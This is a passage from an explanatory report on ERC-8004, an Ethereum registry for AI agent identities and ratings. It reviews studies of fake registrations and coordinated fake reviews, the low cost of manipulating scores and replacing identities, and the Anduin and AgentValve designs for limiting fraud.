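- **Validation:** independent checkers record whether an agent's work passed, for example after repeating the computation with their own money at stake. This registry had no confirmed live deployment by mid-May 2026.

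The identity token is transferable, so an owner can sell an agent's name with its ratings. Customers who trust the name would then rely on a record that somebody else earned.

The standard doesn't handle payments or prices, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. It also relies on outside software to detect fake reviewers and do any serious scoring. The reputation contract can calculate an average, but whoever requests it must list the reviewers to include, and so must already know which ones to believe.

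### Who registers and who rates

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback record on three blockchains from launch until May 13, 2026. The records start on January 29 for Ethereum and February 3 for the other two.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
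| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with feedback only from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of all the agents, and on BNB Smart Chain tens of thousands of agents share one description of a trading bot. Reserving a name isn't dishonest, and some platforms register agents in bulk and pass them on to users. But the number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of working agents, and even the 3% to 15% may be too high, because a listed service may not work. Registrations have kept growing since. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a count of more than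 550,000 by October. ASPERN, a site that tracks money managed by agents, counts 941,317 but reports that only 22% have a readable description.

Evidence of payment might be missing only because genuine customers didn't bother to attach it. To check, Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers on Base who had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test would miss customers who paid in some other way, but they are unlikely to account for most of the other 94%.

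To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced where each reviewer's wallet first got its money and flagged reviewers whose wallets shared a source. An exchange or a platform that funds its customers' wallets would produce the same pattern, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. On Base, 770 feedback records came with proof of payment, and at least 668 of the proofs could be traced to a real payment into a shared escrow. Yet 92.6% of the 770 records came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as for feedback with no evidence. Either the coordinated reviewers spent real money, or the method flagged real customers.

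The reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence of coordination. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of the chain's feedback, and most of their scores were only 70. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged records raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of this activity may therefore be automated filler rather than an attempt to promote particular sellers, though it is useless to buyers either way.

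### A good score for less than a cent

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of A, and buyers trust agents that average at least 90 out of 100. The number of fake perfect ratings it needs is

k = n(90 − A)/(100 − 90), rounded up

An agent with three ratings that average 87 needs only one fake rating. Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to labels that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, and the median agent on each of the three chains also needed one. The median cost of submitting a record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

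Damaging a competitor's rating is just as cheap, because the registry accepts almost any number, including negative ones. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. If buyers used the plain average, a single record of about −155,000 would reduce it to zero.

Using the median would stop one extreme number from deciding the score, but a handful of fake records could still decide it. Rated agents on Base have about four records each, so five fakes would usually be enough to control the median, at a total cost of about 1.4 cents. Requiring proof of payment would add little to that cost, because sellers can pay themselves and lose only the transaction fee.

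It is less clear how much money anyone has lost because of these scores. The agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70, 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but that figure covers all of an agent's traceable income, not just the extra business a better score would bring. The study also doesn't show that any buyer relied on the plain average, which the standard warns against. Still, a buyer's agent should give a high score no more weight than the seller's advertising, since the seller could have produced both.

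### The price of a new name

Repeat business keeps a receiver honest when the return ratio r is at most δ, the value today of a dollar earned next round. This works only if the sender can recognize a returning receiver that cheated before.

Suppose instead that a receiver can keep the whole multiplied amount mx, buy a new identity for F before the next round, and be trusted again at once. Its future business is then the same whether it cheats or not, so future business drops out of the comparison. By cheating it gains rmx, the amount it should have returned, and pays F one round later, which is worth δF today. Honesty pays at least as well when

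δF ≥ rmx, or F ≥ rmx/δ

With $10 sent, m = 3, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a new identity has to cost at least $16.67.

Actual identities cost far less. Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of registering an agent in their own contract, which comes to 2.5 to 12.5 cents at the Ethereum prices they use. Registration under ERC-8004 is a similar operation and probably costs about as much. Even at 12.5 cents, the fee would deter cheating only on transfers of up to 7.5 cents. It is probably a weaker deterrent on Base, where submitting feedback costs a twentieth as much as on Ethereum.

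Senders could protect themselves by refusing to trust newcomers at first. In the example, an honest receiver earns $15 a round, which makes an established identity worth $150. If newcomers get no business for one round, a cheat that starts again under a new identity loses $15, which isn't quite enough to deter it. A two-round wait costs it $28.50, which is enough.

Honest newcomers lose the same $28.50, or 19% of what their business would be worth. A firm that wanted to do only one or two jobs would never get work. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that some such burden is unavoidable when new names are free. An entry fee of $16.67 would be cheaper for honest firms than the two-round wait. A refundable deposit would be cheaper still, but somebody would have to decide when a firm forfeits it.

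A waiting period also fails if cheats can prepare for it. An operator can register a hundred identities at once and let them age together, so that a replacement is always ready. Newcomers therefore have to do something that would cost a cheat money for each new identity, such as a few good jobs at a low price. Under ERC-8004, a cheat can also fake a record of good work, because one invented rating of 100 gives a new agent a perfect average. In May, four fifths of registered agents had no feedback, so a buyer that insisted on ratings would have turned away most honest newcomers but still accepted a cheat who spent a few cents on a fake rating.

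### Anduin and the customers of known sellers

A buyer can also judge an unfamiliar seller by who else has paid it. Researchers at Circle, the company that issues USDC, use this idea in *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system that ranks sellers from past x402 payments and ignores ratings.

Suppose the retailer has paid a dictionary service $6. Another customer has paid the same service $10 and the translation firm $10. This customer links the retailer to the translation firm, and the link is worth $6, the smallest of the three payments along it. A translation firm that wants to cheat can create a thousand fake customers and have them pay it, losing only the fees because the money comes back. But those payments don't raise the firm's score for the retailer until the fake customers also pay the dictionary service, which keeps the money. If they pay it $5 in total, the firm's score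 can't exceed 5, however many identities it uses.

Ramji and colleagues tested several ways of ranking sellers on 813 buyers who later paid a seller they had not used before. Each buyer had about 380 sellers to choose from. The table shows results for the version of Anduin that best combined accuracy and security, and for two simpler methods.

| Ranking method | Buyer's next seller ranked first | Cost of reaching first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of reaching the top ten |
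|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of customers who share a seller with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin predicted purchases about as well as the count of shared customers did, but cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Reaching first place for everyone cost 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days.

The protection is much weaker for the largest buyer, which is the one most worth cheating. It had spent $12,612, and a cheat could reach the top of its list for $291. Since Anduin doesn't limit what a buyer then pays, a single fraudulent sale of $300 would more than cover that cost. The cheat may even lose less than $291, because it might be able to use or resell the dictionary lookups it paid for.

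The accuracy figures measure predictions of which seller a buyer chose next, not the buyer's satisfaction. About half of the buyer-seller pairs had only one payment, so they had no repeat purchase to suggest that the work was good. Some of the choices may also not have been real, and scripted payments like those Ling and colleagues found on Base could be easy to predict.

Anduin's guarantee also assumes that the cheat owns none of the sellers a buyer already uses. A cheat could run an honest dictionary service at a low price until the retailer becomes a customer. The cheat's fake customers could then pay that service any amount, and the cheat would get all the money back. Honest new sellers, meanwhile, have no score until a linked customer tries them.

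### AgentValve and a cap on losses

AgentValve limits payments by how much trust agents extend to each other, measured in money. A contract allows a payment only if there is enough unused trust along one or more chains of agents from the payer to the seller. If honest agents extend $20 of trust to a group of cheats, at most $20 of the honest agents' money can be at risk at any one time. This limit holds even if the cheats have 10,000 identities that vouch for each other, because every chain from an honest buyer to a cheat still has to use part of that $20.

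A payment reserves the trust it uses. That trust becomes available again if the buyer is satisfied or says nothing before a deadline, but it is permanently lost if the buyer complains. If the buyer is satisfied, their direct trust in the seller also grows by the amount of the payment.

A new seller can buy its first trust from a TrustRoot, one of the agents that the system treats as honest from the start. Each dollar of trust costs a dollar, which the seller never gets back. A translation firm, for example, would pay $10 before it could take a $10 order. If it kept the customer's $10 and delivered nothing, it would only break even, while an honest firm that makes $6 a job would recover the fee on its second job. Unlike a flat registration fee, this price rises with the amount a newcomer could steal.

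In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the amount at risk stayed at the cap with up to 10,000 fake identities, while a system that counted positive reviews allowed 10,000 times as much. The cap follows from the design, so this result was certain if the software worked.

On a network of 1,055 participants built from real Ethereum transfers, the system could handle only half of the honest payments sampled, even under the most generous limits tested. Another 44% would have failed under any limits because there wasn't enough trust between the two sides. Nearly all payments went through on denser, artificial networks, so the system may suit a mature market better than today's. Even the simplest payment costs between 4 and 21 cents to process on Ethereum, while the median x402 payment in Anduin's data was one cent.

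The cap limits losses at any one moment, but not total losses over time. Ten good $10 orders raise the retailer's direct trust in a firm by $100, and the firm can then cheat on a $100 order. If the retailer doesn't notice bad translations before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the firm can repeat the fraud. Buyers can also misuse the system by making false complaints, which destroy trust between honest agents. If chains can have at most ten links, malicious buyers can destroy trust worth up to nine times what they have paid honest sellers.

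AgentValve also depends on somebody choosing honest TrustRoots. A market that anyone can enter without permission would still need a few participants that everyone trusts, and the cap is meaningless if a cheat controls one of the TrustRoots.

### The case for a bare registry

De Rossi and colleagues deliberately kept ERC-8004 small and left application-specific logic to other software. This makes sense because a buyer who spends a cent on a query needs less evidence than one who signs a $10,000 contract, and a single official score would suit neither. It would also give cheats a fixed target. If the records are public, rival services can each publish their own scores, and no company controls who may trade. Xiong and colleagues accept that the standard provides public identities and feedback as intended.

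The defense is persuasive for identities, which give later services a common way to refer to an agent. It is weaker for feedback, because no scoring method can recover evidence that reviewers never supplied. Removing the flagged records would leave only about 12,000 of the 155,000 in the study, and most of those also lack proof of a purchase. Anduin and AgentValve don't use this feedback. One relies on payments and the other collects its own feedback, so neither is evidence that better software can turn the existing ratings into a reliable score.

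Additional layers include Helixa, which ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base, and Trustless Agents Plus, which combines an agent's records from different blockchains. RNWY's *ERC-8004* advertises identities that can't be transferred, which would prevent owners from selling a good reputation. But according to Xiong and colleagues, the most important layer, a system for judging the reviewers, does not exist yet.

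Other additions are still drafts. 林 (2026), in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*, describes a proposal from June that would let a buyer require several checkers from different operators to approve an agent's work. The proposal leaves the choice of checkers and any penalties to whoever builds the network. It also needs a way to tell whether two operators are independent, the same problem that fake reviewers create. Two more drafts for agents followed in October, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*, but they cover group decisions and finding agents, not reputation.
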